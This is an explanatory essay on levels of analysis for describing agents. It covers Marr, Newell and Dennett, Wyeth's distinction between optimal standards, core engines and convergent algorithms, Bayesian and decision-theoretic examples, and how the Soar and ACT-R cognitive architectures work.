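# Levels of analysis for agency, and whether Solomonoff induction can be the core of an agent's cognition

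## What it means to describe an agent at a level

A level of analysis is the kind of question that a description of a system answers. One can ask what problem a pocket calculator solves, what procedure it follows, or what circuits it consists of, and a full answer to one of these questions leaves the others open. Cognitive scientists developed schemes of levels in the 1970s and 1980s to organize their claims about brains and programs. The same schemes apply to any agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a very general definition of an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Candidates include people, animals and some machines.

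Levels matter because a statement about how minds work can be true as an ideal and false as a mechanism. For example, "intelligent agents are Bayesian" means roughly that they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Someone who says this may mean that no other way of revising beliefs does better, or that brains and artificial intelligence (AI) systems actually manipulate probabilities inside. Evidence for one claim need not support the other, and the two can differ greatly. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) observed that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, gets the top score on a measure of intelligence that ignores how much computation an agent needs, but a machine built to that design would compute forever and never act.

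Researchers who work with idealised agents sometimes explain at length how their models should not be read. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of successors much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. If such an agent acts only on what it can prove, a theorem of logic causes trouble, because the agent cannot prove that the proofs of a successor using the same logic are reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed only that a simple formalism can make one conceptual difficulty clear enough to work on. They did not think the difficulty would block AI, and they did not recommend their formalism for a real system. Nor did they hold that a realistic agent, with limited computing power and uncertain beliefs, would be their logical agent scaled up with some probability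 added. They used first-order logic because logicians have standard tools for using it to reason about itself, although they thought it a poor fit to most environments outside a computer chip. Their caution was sensible, since Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, later sketched tiling results for agents that choose by weighing outcomes by their probability, and the obstacle from logic does not apply to those agents.

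### The vocabulary of agents

In the usual formal picture, an agent and its environment, meaning everything the agent interacts with, exchange signals in turns. At each turn, the agent receives information from the environment, called an observation, and responds with an action. A policy is a map from observations to actions that specifies what the agent does after any possible history. It describes the agent's behaviour completely but not its inner workings, so two agents with the same policy may have nothing in common internally.

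A prior is the probability that an agent gives to a hypothesis before an observation, and a posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(h | s) = P(s | h) × P(h) / P(s)

Here h is the hypothesis and s the observation. P(s | h) is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and P(s) is its probability averaged over all the hypotheses. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone takes a coin without looking, so the prior for the two-headed coin is 1/2. They toss it and see heads. The probability of heads is 1 for the two-headed coin and 1/2 for the fair one, so P(s) is 1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The posterior for the two-headed coin is therefore 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. A second head raises it to 4/5 and a third to 8/9, but a tail on any toss reduces it to zero.

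A machine could display the right posterior after each toss by doing the multiplication and division above, or by looking up the number of heads so far on a printed card with the entries 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on. Nobody who saw only the display could tell which method the machine used. "This machine is Bayesian" is true in both cases as a claim about output, but as a claim about procedure it is true only if the machine does the arithmetic.

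A function is computable if some finite program, given any permitted input, returns the correct output after finitely many steps. There is no upper limit on the number of steps. The best policy for chess is computable because a program could in principle search every line of play, even though the full table of best moves is too large to write down. For some other functions, no such program exists. The standard example, from Alan Turing, is the function that takes any program and returns whether that program will ever stop.

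### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In his book on vision, Marr (1982) explained it with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds. To explain why it adds rather than, for instance, multiplies the prices, Marr pointed to what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund cancels its price. These conditions don't quite define addition, though Marr took it to be a theorem that they do. A register that charged the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the prices would meet all of them, and would charge $1.26 for two one-dollar items. Excluding it requires a further condition, such as that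 a one-cent item always adds one cent to the bill. The slip does no harm to Marr's scheme, but it shows that a list of reasonable conditions at this level can single out less than it seems to.

The algorithmic level concerns how the device adds, so the designer has to choose both a representation for the numbers and a procedure. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others hard. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is very awkward in Roman numerals. With Arabic numerals, the register can use the method taught in school, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. To add 37 and 25, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, and adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6, for a total of 62. This method depends on the notation and wouldn't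 work with Roman numerals.

The implementation level describes how the algorithm is physically realised. A child with a pencil, a register with transistors and an old register with gears may all follow the same carrying rule. Marr's more extravagant example was a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, which plays tic-tac-toe by the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

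The number of levels is partly a matter of convenience. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) listed four, including a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. He treated the levels as nearly independent both then and in 1982, when he described them as coupled "only loosely" because the task and the hardware each influence the choice of algorithm but leave many options. The University of Basel's *Three Levels of Analyses*, a recent teaching text, puts more weight on the coupling, since a goal narrows the range of algorithms and any algorithm for a brain must be feasible in neural tissue. The two accounts differ in emphasis, and the difference matters a good deal when computing power is scarce.

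Marr used the levels to decide which part of an explanation a piece of evidence or criticism could affect. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for stereo vision, the matching of the two eyes' images. Experiments on human perception counted against the earlier algorithm and in favour of the later one, but the theory of what stereo vision computes stayed the same. Some people objected that a computer could not do what a brain does, because brains work in parallel and computers work serially. Marr replied that this difference belongs to the algorithmic level, since a programmer can rewrite any parallel process as a serial program. He also defended the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose grammar the computer scientist Terry Winograd had criticised because it would not run on a computer. Marr answered that Chomsky had specified what the correct analysis of an English sentence is, and that finding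 a procedure to produce it is a separate task.

This defence has a limit, which Marr partly conceded. He allowed that some of the odder restrictions in Chomsky's grammar might result from the limited computing power available for decoding sentences. If so, what looked like a pure specification of the task included a fact about mechanism.

### Knowledge, goals and the observer

Unlike a cash register, whose job shopkeepers fixed in advance, an agent has to do different things depending on what it wants and knows. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a separate level for describing this, directly above the level of programs and symbols in the hierarchy that engineers use for computers. At the knowledge level, an agent has a body that can act, a store of knowledge and a set of goals. Under the principle of rationality, the only law at this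 level, the agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell deliberately left out internal structure so that an observer could predict the agent without knowing how it works inside. People reason this way when they expect a friend to turn up at a restaurant because she knows the address and promised to come.

The principle alone often fails to pick out an action, so Newell considered ways to repair it. If two actions serve the same goal, the agent may take either. It prefers an action that serves two goals to an action that serves only one. If goals conflict, the agent needs preferences among them, and if outcomes are uncertain, it needs something like expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Newell concluded that no principle of this sort settles what an agent will do in every real situation. A theorist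 can assign the agent a complete set of preferences over all combinations of outcomes, but Newell thought this abandons the enterprise, because the preferences then determine the actions directly and knowledge no longer helps explain them. He called the knowledge level a useful but quite imperfect approximation.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett came to a similar kind of description by asking how people predict things. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three strategies. The physical stance is to work out what a thing will do from its constitution and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will work as its makers intended. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but if the clock were filled with liquid helium, only the physical stance would work. The intentional stance is to treat the thing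 as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly, as people do when they play against a chess computer. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the facts require.

One objection is that the strategy works on anything. For example, it correctly predicts that a lectern will stay where it is, if we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett answered that the stance predicts nothing here that we didn't already know. He also imagined Martians who could predict every movement on Wall Street from the motions of particles. They would miss something if they did not see that countless different finger movements and vocal sounds all count as ordering 500 shares of General Motors, with the same effect on the market. Dennett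 concluded that we are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

Newell added to Marr's account a computational level for whole agents, with knowledge and goals in place of a fixed task. He also made a stronger claim about its status than Dennett did. He thought that computer levels belong to nature and are "not just a point of view", because most electronic circuits have no description at the level of logic. He treated the claim that a system has a knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out wrong. Dennett added predictive success as a test for when talk of beliefs and goals is warranted. Passing the test reveals little about the mechanism. For example, a housefly that chases another fly seems to want to catch it, and predictions on that basis do well. But as Marr described, the fly's steering depends on little more than the angle of the target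 in its visual field and how fast that angle changes, with settings that suit another fly a few inches away. An elephant a hundred yards off could trigger the same pursuit, and the fly would miss.

### Parts, wholes and degrees of agency

The word "level" has other uses, and two are easily confused with levels of analysis. One is in biology, where cells are said to be at a higher level than molecules because they have molecules as parts. Craver, in *Levels*, suggests asking of any such scheme what items it ranks, what puts one item above another, and what puts two on the same level. In a part-whole scheme, the items are things and the higher ones contain the lower, whereas Marr's items are questions about a single thing. A cash register's carrying rule, for example, is not a component that contains the transistors. Conversely, a single adding circuit is part of the register, and one can ask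 all three of Marr's questions about it alone. A neuroscientist who moves from brain regions to single cells has changed the object of study, but may still be asking what it computes.

Levels can also be confused with degrees of agency, which seem to increase from a thermostat to a foraging animal to a person planning a career. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, doubt that one scale can capture agency, and propose a profile over seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room also has a low profile, but a different one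 from the larva's.

Philosophers disagree about where on such a series real agency starts. On the standard conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, agency requires intentional action, and most defenders of the associated theory also require inner states that represent the world. Donald Davidson restricted the relevant attitudes to creatures with language. Dennett would count the thermostat, though only barely, and thought it would be a better candidate if it had eyes to spot shivering occupants, enough geography to infer cold from "Winnipeg in December", and the job of buying its own fuel. The simple device could just as well regulate a water tank or the speed of a train, but the enriched one is suited to hardly anything except keeping a room warm, and Dennett thought it would therefore have beliefs about heat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers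 another criterion, a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical account covers just those cases, so saying that it wants food unifies behavior that physiology would explain case by case. One simple mechanism already explains everything a thermostat does, so describing it in terms of wants adds no such unity.

Levels of analysis separate different questions about one system, without ranking the descriptions that answer them. The thermostat has a task (heat the room when it is colder than the setting), a procedure (compare two values) and a physical form (perhaps a strip of metal that bends as it cools), and the planner also has all three. Degrees of agency, by contrast, compare different systems. An idealised standard of behaviour is therefore not the same thing as a very advanced agent, even when both are called "perfectly rational".

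### Whether the scheme fits a whole mind

Marr worked on early vision, a specialised process with a fairly definite job. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2005 that Marr's scheme does not extend much further. Jurjako (2025), in *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?*, sets out two arguments from Bermúdez and replies to both.

Bermúdez starts by claiming that Marr's method needs a well-specified task before anyone can look for algorithms. Modules, in the sense Bermúdez takes from Jerry Fodor, have such a task. They handle a narrow domain and are closed to information from elsewhere in the mind, whereas general reasoning can draw on any information. Jurjako answers with the example of a person who sees sunshine, hears rain, and concludes that it is sunny and raining at once. That inference draws on separate senses, but researchers can still describe it as a mapping from some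 representations to others, propose Bayesian or logical procedures for it, and look for those procedures in the brain. Jurjako does not think the difficulty of writing an algorithm today is an objection in principle. That is a fair reply as far as it goes, but "representations in, representations out" specifies a task in much less detail than the shopper's rules for a bill, and it excludes very little.

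Bermúdez's other argument was that, for the mind as a whole, it is very difficult, "perhaps even impossible", to identify tasks determinate enough to yield algorithms. Jurjako replies with active inference, a theory on which a mind's overall function is to keep its owner out of surprising states. The surprisal of a sensory state s is −log P(s), where P(s) is its probability. In the coin example, a first toss of heads has probability 3/4 and a surprisal of about 0.4 bits, and tails has probability 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits. A fish would find it very surprising to be on land but not to be in water. An organism can reduce surprise by revising its model of the world or by acting to change the world. Reducing surprise is then the computational theory for the whole mind, with approximate Bayesian inference as the algorithm and neural circuits as the implementation. Bermúdez may no longer press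 the point, since the latest edition of his textbook largely omits these arguments, according to Jurjako.

Jurjako's reply shows that one can state a function for a whole mind, but the function is so general that it cannot by itself explain much about how a person thinks. Theorists apply the same mathematics to single cells, and Jurjako acknowledges critics who complain that the framework does too little to distinguish cognitive systems from others. Bermúdez's phrase also combines two separate demands, a determinate task and an algorithm that performs it. A task can be determinate even if no algorithm performs it. Solomonoff induction, which predicts by weighing every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity, gives a general predictor a task as exact as addition, but no program can carry it out in full.

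## Optimal standards, core engines and convergent algorithms

A person, unlike a cash register, can learn new ways to add. Someone who learned on an abacus may later learn the column method, or find a shortcut for prices that end in 99 cents. The algorithm a person uses could therefore mean either a method they have picked up or the process by which they pick up methods, and Marr's algorithmic level covers both. In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo advised by Marcus Hutter, proposed a scheme of levels that separates them.

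### Wyeth's three levels

An optimal standard describes the best performance an agent could show, seen from outside. It is Marr's computational level restricted to agents, without the requirement that the best performance be computable. Wyeth took Marr to have had at least computable solutions in mind. On that reading, the perfect policy for chess would fit Marr's computational level, while AIXI and Solomonoff induction can serve only as optimal standards.

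The other two levels divide Marr's algorithmic level. A core engine is whatever fundamentally drives an agent's cognition, if anything does. A convergent algorithm is a method of thought that sufficiently general agents are likely to discover and use, whatever their design. Wyeth split the level because an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, could run an algorithm either because its programmers wrote it in or because the machine worked it out and adopted it.

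The same calculation can fall on either side of this line, because a module that programmers install could have exactly the same code as one the machine writes for itself. For example, a Markov decision process models a task in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Many video games fit this model exactly, and a version for agents that see only part of the state fits many robots. Wyeth wrote in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* that it would not be shocking if the first AGI came with a module for solving such tasks, but expected an AGI to use the framework only if it had invented the idea itself and found it useful.

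The two algorithmic levels also differ in scope. A claim about a core engine can be true of only one kind of mind, such as the human mind, whereas a claim about a convergent algorithm always concerns a range of minds, including some that nobody has built. Wyeth largely set aside Marr's third level, implementation, but warned that a brain or an artificial neural network is ultimately a huge circuit and may contain tricks that blur the line between hardware and software.

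### What would count as evidence

The three questions suggest tests for the levels, though Wyeth did not propose any. A claim about an optimal standard must specify how success is measured and which situations the agent may face. Once both are fixed, the claim is mathematical and can be proved, or refuted by finding a policy with a better score.

In the earlier example of a drawer with one fair coin and one two-headed coin, a first toss of heads raises the probability that the coin is two-headed to 2/3. The probability of a second head is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If forecasters are scored by their average surprisal, where lower is better, a forecast of 5/6 has the best expected score, about 0.65 bits. A forecaster who ignores the first toss and repeats the original 3/4 does slightly worse, at about 0.68 bits, and one who is now certain of heads risks an infinite penalty. The best forecast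 depends on the set-up, so a survey of how people actually bet on coins could not change it. But if we are wrong about the set-up and a trickster always hands over the two-headed coin, certainty of heads is the better forecast.

A claim about a core engine needs evidence from inside the agent, or from changes to its circumstances that distinguish one mechanism from another. For example, we can identify the machine that reads its answers from a printed card by adding a second fair coin to the drawer. The correct posterior for the two-headed coin after one head is then 1/2. A machine that calculates will display 1/2 once someone tells it about the extra coin, while the card will still say 2/3. But the machine may have learned to calculate. To show that the calculation is the engine, an investigator would need to find it at work both before and after the learning it is supposed to drive. Wyeth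 treated this persistence as almost part of the definition, since an engine keeps running while the agent discovers and uses new methods. An agent that loses its engine should also stop learning methods altogether, whereas one that loses only a learned method can learn it again.

To show that agents converge on a method, we need many agents that reached it independently. Ten students who learned Bayes' rule from one textbook count as a single case, and a language model trained on that textbook adds little. The best evidence would come from agents with different designs and histories. A highly general agent that never adopts the method, and does no worse for it, would count against the claim. This test risks being circular, because a defender can always reply that such an agent was not "sufficiently general". The claim has content only if we can measure generality without checking whether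 an agent uses the method.

### "Minds are Bayesian" at each level

There is a strong case for Bayesian updating as an optimal standard wherever an agent's information fits into a prior. Wyeth's example was filtering, which means estimating something hidden from a series of noisy signals, as a radar operator does when tracking an aircraft. The case weakens when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose the coin from the drawer is bent and lands heads 70% of the time. A Bayesian who considered only the two original hypotheses, a fair coin and a two-headed one, will rule out the two-headed coin at the first tail and forecast heads at 1/2 from then on, with an average surprisal of 1 bit a toss. Someone who counts heads will approach a forecast of 0.7 and an average of about 0.88 bits. Wyeth later put more weight on the condition that one of the hypotheses be true, and still endorsed the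 Bayesian approach, in particular where one can write down a reasonable set of hypotheses that contains the truth.

As a claim about the core engine, "minds are Bayesian" means that brains manipulate probabilities natively. Wyeth suspects that human brains do, partly because human inferences tend to resemble Bayesian calculations based on a few random samples, and partly because infants seem to make some probability judgments before anyone could have taught them. But Wyeth also described a rival explanation, in which Bayes' rule is often the best way to infer, so a brain with some other engine might learn to imitate it in one situation after another. That engine might be a mixture of specialised procedures that has more in common with frequentist statistics, which judges a method by how often it goes wrong in the long run. There might also be several candidates for the engine, or none.

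As a claim about convergence, it means that capable minds of many kinds come to use Bayes' rule. Humans have discovered the rule and apply it deliberately where intuition is unreliable, such as in medical diagnosis. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. The probability that a patient who tests positive is ill is then 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9%. A doctor who considers only the 90% will badly overestimate the danger. The human discovery of Bayes' rule shows that a general mind can find it and benefit from it, but is only weak evidence that most general minds would, since all the known discoverers belong to one species.

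The three claims are logically independent. A standard does not imply an engine. Perfect chess is a clear standard, but no human or machine meets it by looking up moves in a full table of the best ones. An engine need not meet an optimal standard either, because evolution and engineering both produce mechanisms that merely work well enough, such as the housefly's steering rule, which could make it chase an elephant. An agent can also run an engine without knowing anything about it. Wyeth remarked that people can get through high school without learning Bayes' rule, and if their brains are Bayesian, they use it anyway. Conversely, a doctor who works through the calculation above has adopted a method that may be nothing like the process that led her to adopt it.

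Optimal standards can also differ from convergent algorithms. The best method may require so much computation that no real agent uses it, and many agents may settle on the same suboptimal shortcut. Still, a standard gives some evidence about the other levels. Wyeth called optimal standards a guide to which kinds of thinking might be useful, and both evolution and learning tend to favour what is useful. For the same reason, the optimality of Bayes' rule would help explain either a Bayesian engine or a learned imitation of one, so it does not let us tell which of the two an agent has.

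### Borderline cases

A convergent algorithm, in Wyeth's sense, is one that diverse agents reliably invent and also use to make decisions in many kinds of situation. Merge sort is a useful contrast. It sorts a list by cutting it in half, sorting each half in the same way, and merging the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. For a million items it needs about 20 million comparisons, whereas inserting the items one at a time into a growing sorted list can take hundreds of billions. People discovered merge sort, and other agents with long lists to sort would probably discover it too, but Wyeth left it out because it seems unlikely to be central to intelligence. It plausibly meets the first condition but is too specialised for the second. The same goes for a program that a predictor works out to represent one part of the world, such as the tides. There is no sharp boundary,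 because how widely an agent uses a method is a matter of degree.

Functional decision theory is harder to classify, since it is a general approach to making decisions. On this theory, an agent decides as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in any copies of the agent. Its supporters often motivate it with odd situations, such as an agent playing against an exact clone of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. Wyeth doubted that evolution needed to produce such a theory, and was not sure that an efficient approximation exists, so it is a poor candidate for the engine of human intelligence. Wyeth placed it at the convergent level instead. Whatever the engine is, it should be flexible enough to let an agent invent functional decision theory when circumstances demand it, and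 respond to sound philosophical arguments for switching to it.

This classification is reasonable, but it raises a problem at the level of standards. Wyeth thought that AIXI is usually about the right standard and does not need functional decision theory. But in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth was also fairly convinced that functional decision theory is correct within its own domain. If an agent is right to switch to functional decision theory when it meets its clones, some standard must rank that theory above the old one in those cases, and the old theory cannot already have been perfect by that standard. Wyeth's main answer was that the domain is narrow, because the theory helps mostly among simple, exactly specified programs that someone can clone perfectly. Complex neural networks that differ a little probably lose the necessary connection quickly. This answer works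 well for animals but is less reassuring for software, since an operator can run many exact copies of one network.

Self-modification is a more direct problem for the definition of a core engine. Wyeth did not usually count adopting a new idea or strategy as self-modification, even if it is a strategy for thinking. But an agent that rewrites its own code could replace the engine itself. Programmers do something similar when they build a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for a new language. They write a crude compiler by hand, use it to translate a better one written in the new language, and then discard the first, which the finished system no longer needs. If an agent did the same, the method it had discovered would become its engine. An agent's core engine is therefore best defined over some period. Wyeth guessed that the decision theories an agent would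 discover and adopt are closely connected to those that tile, meaning that they survive the agent's changes to itself.

Douglas Hofstadter describes consciousness as a "strange loop". On Wyeth's reading, this implies that the engine is made up of the very algorithms it discovers, so the two are not separate. Wyeth recalled that Hofstadter's group had built toy systems along these lines, which drew small programs from a "code-rack", tried to combine them, and ran them in parallel. Wyeth found the idea fairly plausible but doubted that brains work this way, because a stable engine seems more practical, more robust, and easier for evolution to produce.

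These are only plausibility arguments, and Hofstadter's supporters could fairly ask for evidence. A core engine has to explain a good part of the agent's intelligence. Even the toy systems need some fixed part to draw programs from the rack, which is a partial reply to Hofstadter, but a bare scheduler explains very little. Every digital computer has a fixed cycle of fetching and executing instructions, and nobody would call this cycle the core of a chess program's skill. If everything that explained a mind's abilities turned out to be learned, Hofstadter would be right in substance, even with a scheduler running underneath.

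### Whether there is an elegant theory to find

Wyeth has described the appeal of a core algorithm that would fit on half a page of a textbook. Such a concise theory might exist whether or not human brains use it. The series *Meta-theory of rationality* raises the more general questions of how elegant we should expect algorithms for intelligence to be, and which concepts belong in an AGI's root design.

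Under expected utility theory, the established theory of ideal choice, an agent should prefer the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good each result is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can start from the probabilities and utilities and work out what to prefer, or start from the preferences and derive the numbers. If we derive the numbers from the preferences, they summarise a pattern of choices, and the agent need not contain them. Expected utility can therefore be a standard for an agent's choices even if it is not the engine that produces them.

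Real agents are bounded. According to Arbital's *Bounded agent*, they have limited computing power and memory, their sensors are noisy, the world keeps changing while they deliberate, and their environment is larger than they are and cannot be fully simulated in time. Some researchers think that intelligence is essentially the skill of coping with such limits, and that a theory which assumes them away therefore leaves out much of the subject.

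In the February 2026 post *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth disputed the title, a common saying among researchers who study the mathematical foundations of agency. People usually offer it as a reason to delay AI development until certain mathematics is done. Wyeth was about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong description. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents. Wyeth compared agency to life, which has general principles such as evolution, widespread features such as DNA, and hard limits from thermodynamics. But living things also use a huge variety of mechanisms, and no short theory covers them all.

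One commenter replied that critics accept that there is a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, but think its anomalies and limitations point to a much better one. The commenter compared the situation to physics before Einstein, when people could have defended the existing ideas of space and time by pointing to their accurate predictions. Wyeth answered that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents and that, unlike in physics, there is no prior reason to expect an elegant unified theory of bounded ones. He suggested that different models may suit different aspects of agency. He added that special relativity grew out of a specific problem, the constant speed of light, and that most scientific progress outside physics does not come from one elegant theory replacing another.

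Another comment was based on a correspondence principle. Under this principle, a theory of the best agent for a given limit on computing power should come to agree with the theory of unbounded agents as the limit grows to infinity, just as relativity agrees with Newton's mechanics at low speeds. Wyeth accepted this as a condition on any clean theory of bounded agency but pointed out that it does not show that such a theory exists. The commenter had not meant it as a proof, and thought the two of them started from different expectations about how often elegant theories turn up.

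The condition is also weaker than it looks. Suppose two chess programs search a fixed number of moves ahead and then estimate how good each position is, one by counting pieces and the other by picking a random number. If they search every line to the end of the game, they no longer need the estimates, and both play perfectly. At a depth of four moves, the program that counts pieces plays far better. A theory of bounded play should explain this difference, but both programs meet the condition of playing perfectly in the limit. Newton's mechanics constrained relativity much more tightly, because physicists had checked it against centuries of observations, whereas nobody has observed an unbounded agent. Wyeth's argument is the stronger one, although it leaves open whether someone will find an elegant theory by other means.

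Another commenter drew an objection from the history of biology, arguing that Wyeth's reassurances would have sounded just as good before Darwin. A naturalist after Linnaeus, with every species catalogued, might have felt that the confusion was over. The commenter accepted that bounded agents will always involve details that no theory can remove, but denied that this rules out deep understanding. A laptop's operating system has to handle a keyboard, a screen and several kinds of memory, yet its layered design makes it far easier to understand than unstructured machine code. This is a good argument against concluding that nothing important is left to discover just because there is no short complete theory. Wyeth suspected that the present theory of agency is more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, but admitted that he didn't know the history well enough to be sure.

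In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth also questioned whether the theory of agents has a natural boundary, since agents figure things out and anything they figure out may then become part of the theory. If the core includes Bayesian probability, it is hard to say why it should include the rule for updating but not the rest of statistics. Wyeth thought the usual unstated answer was that the core is whatever one needs to build a self-improving agent, but suspected that engineers could build one with very little theory by continuing with current machine learning.

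The commenter who had brought up biology proposed a different boundary. The core would consist of the elements that a mind converges on over time, that determine its ultimate effects on the world, and that tend to survive when it modifies itself. One example was a person's decision never to torture anyone pointlessly, which could last through radical changes to everything else about them. Wyeth's core engine is there from the start, whereas the commenter's core is what remains at the end, so the first compiler would belong to Wyeth's core but not to the commenter's. There could be an elegant theory of the end point even if the mechanisms that lead there are messy.

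Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has suggested that a better paradigm might treat a capable agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents, each with its own way of describing the world. If one subagent produces a clever and convoluted plan, another may be unable to criticise it in the plan's own terms but still expect it to fail, based on rules of thumb. A robust agent needs a way to take that warning into account. Ngo expects coalitions and AIXI-like agents to behave alike in the limit of optimality, which would satisfy the correspondence principle. Short of that limit, Ngo thinks the coalition model will describe realistic agents much better, including agents well beyond human ability.

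Wyeth objected that a basic chess engine has no subagents, only a search and a fixed way of scoring positions, and that strong optimisation tends to turn subagents into mere components of a single system. Ngo's claim, however, concerns agents that have to form new concepts, which chess programs of this type never do, so the engine is not a decisive counterexample. Ngo agreed that the idea still needs much more mathematical structure, starting with an account of which kinds of coalition subagents would settle on if they bargained over the terms.

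## Cognitive architectures as proposals for the core

A cognitive architecture is the part of a mind that stays fixed while its knowledge changes. It includes the mind's kinds of memory, how they store knowledge, and the procedures for learning and choosing actions. Someone who learns chess gains knowledge but keeps the same architecture. Researchers usually build architectures as working software, which Laird (2022) regards as the implementation of a general theory of intelligence in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*.

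Each architecture is therefore an explicit claim about the core engine, which in Wyeth's sense is the part that keeps running while the agent learns new methods. Anyone can test the claim by running the program on a task and seeing how much of the task the fixed part performs.

### Soar on a small task

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s. It is based on the hypothesis that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of selecting operators and applying them to a state. The state represents the current situation, and an operator is anything that changes it, such as moving a block, adding two numbers or recalling a fact. The Soar manual separates the architecture, which all users share, from the program, the knowledge someone adds for a particular task. The architecture can't solve any problem without such knowledge.

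In the Soar manual's standard example, three blocks A, B and C stand on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A move takes a block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another clear block. Soar holds the current situation in working memory and stores its skills as if-then rules.

Each cycle starts with an input phase, which adds new sensory data to working memory. Elaboration follows, in which all rules that match the situation fire in parallel until no new rule matches. Some rules draw conclusions, for example that a block is clear because nothing is on it. Others propose operators. Here they propose six, since each of the three blocks can go onto either of the other two. Further rules may add preferences, such as that one move is better than another.

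A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to select one operator. The program supplied with the manual rates the six moves as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. Without the rule that makes them equal, Soar cannot choose and reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, a separate workspace whose subgoal is to settle the choice, and runs the same cycle there.

If Soar has rules for looking ahead, it can simulate each opening move in the substate. If B goes onto C, A can follow, and the tower is finished in two moves. If B goes onto A, the tower takes three moves, because B can then go straight from A to C. The other four openings take four moves each, because a block has to go back to the table first. The substate therefore produces a preference for moving B onto C, which ends the impasse, and Soar discards the substate. Application rules then carry out the move. If a robot were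 attached, an output phase would send the command to its arm.

Soar also learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate to find which facts about the original situation the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action. In this case the rule would be roughly "if the middle block can go onto the bottom one, prefer that move". The next time the situation arises, the rule fires at once, so there is no impasse.

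According to Laird, the current version of chunking ensures that a new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. This guarantee doesn't cover errors in the reasoning itself, so if the look-ahead used a wrong model of how blocks move, Soar would turn the mistake into a permanent rule.

Soar separates engine from method unusually clearly. The cycle, the response to an impasse and the learning procedure stay the same. Look-ahead search arises in the substate rather than being built into the architecture, and it can take the form of several well-known methods, depending on what the agent knows about comparing positions. Chunking can later make the search unnecessary.

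### ACT-R and the Standard Model of the Mind

The psychologist John Anderson designed ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour, including how long people take and what they forget. Soar's designers cared more about building capable agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) found the two similar in overall structure but different in several important details.

Soar's working memory can hold any number of linked facts. ACT-R's is a fixed set of buffers, each able to hold one small bundle of facts, so an ACT-R agent has to store many intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them later. ACT-R selects a single rule in each cycle, based on how well it matches and how useful it has been, whereas in Soar many rules combine to propose, compare and apply one operator. Unlike Soar, ACT-R doesn't automatically create a substate for thinking about a choice it can't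 make.

Memory retrieval is where ACT-R makes some of its most exact predictions. Each stored fact has an activation, which in its basic form is

A = ln(Σ t_j^(−d))

where t_j is the time since the j-th use of the fact and d is a rate of decay, usually 0.5. A fact used 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago has activation ln(0.5 + 0.1), or about −0.5. One used only once, 100 seconds ago, has activation ln(0.1), or about −2.3. Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−A), so the first fact comes back six times as fast. Activation serves as an estimate of how likely the agent is to need the fact, which means that ACT-R has a forecast of sorts built into its engine. But the rules cannot read this number. Laird describes a "wall" between an agent's data and the figures that the architecture keeps about them, in both ACT-R and Soar. An agent could run on such estimates without having any concept of probability.

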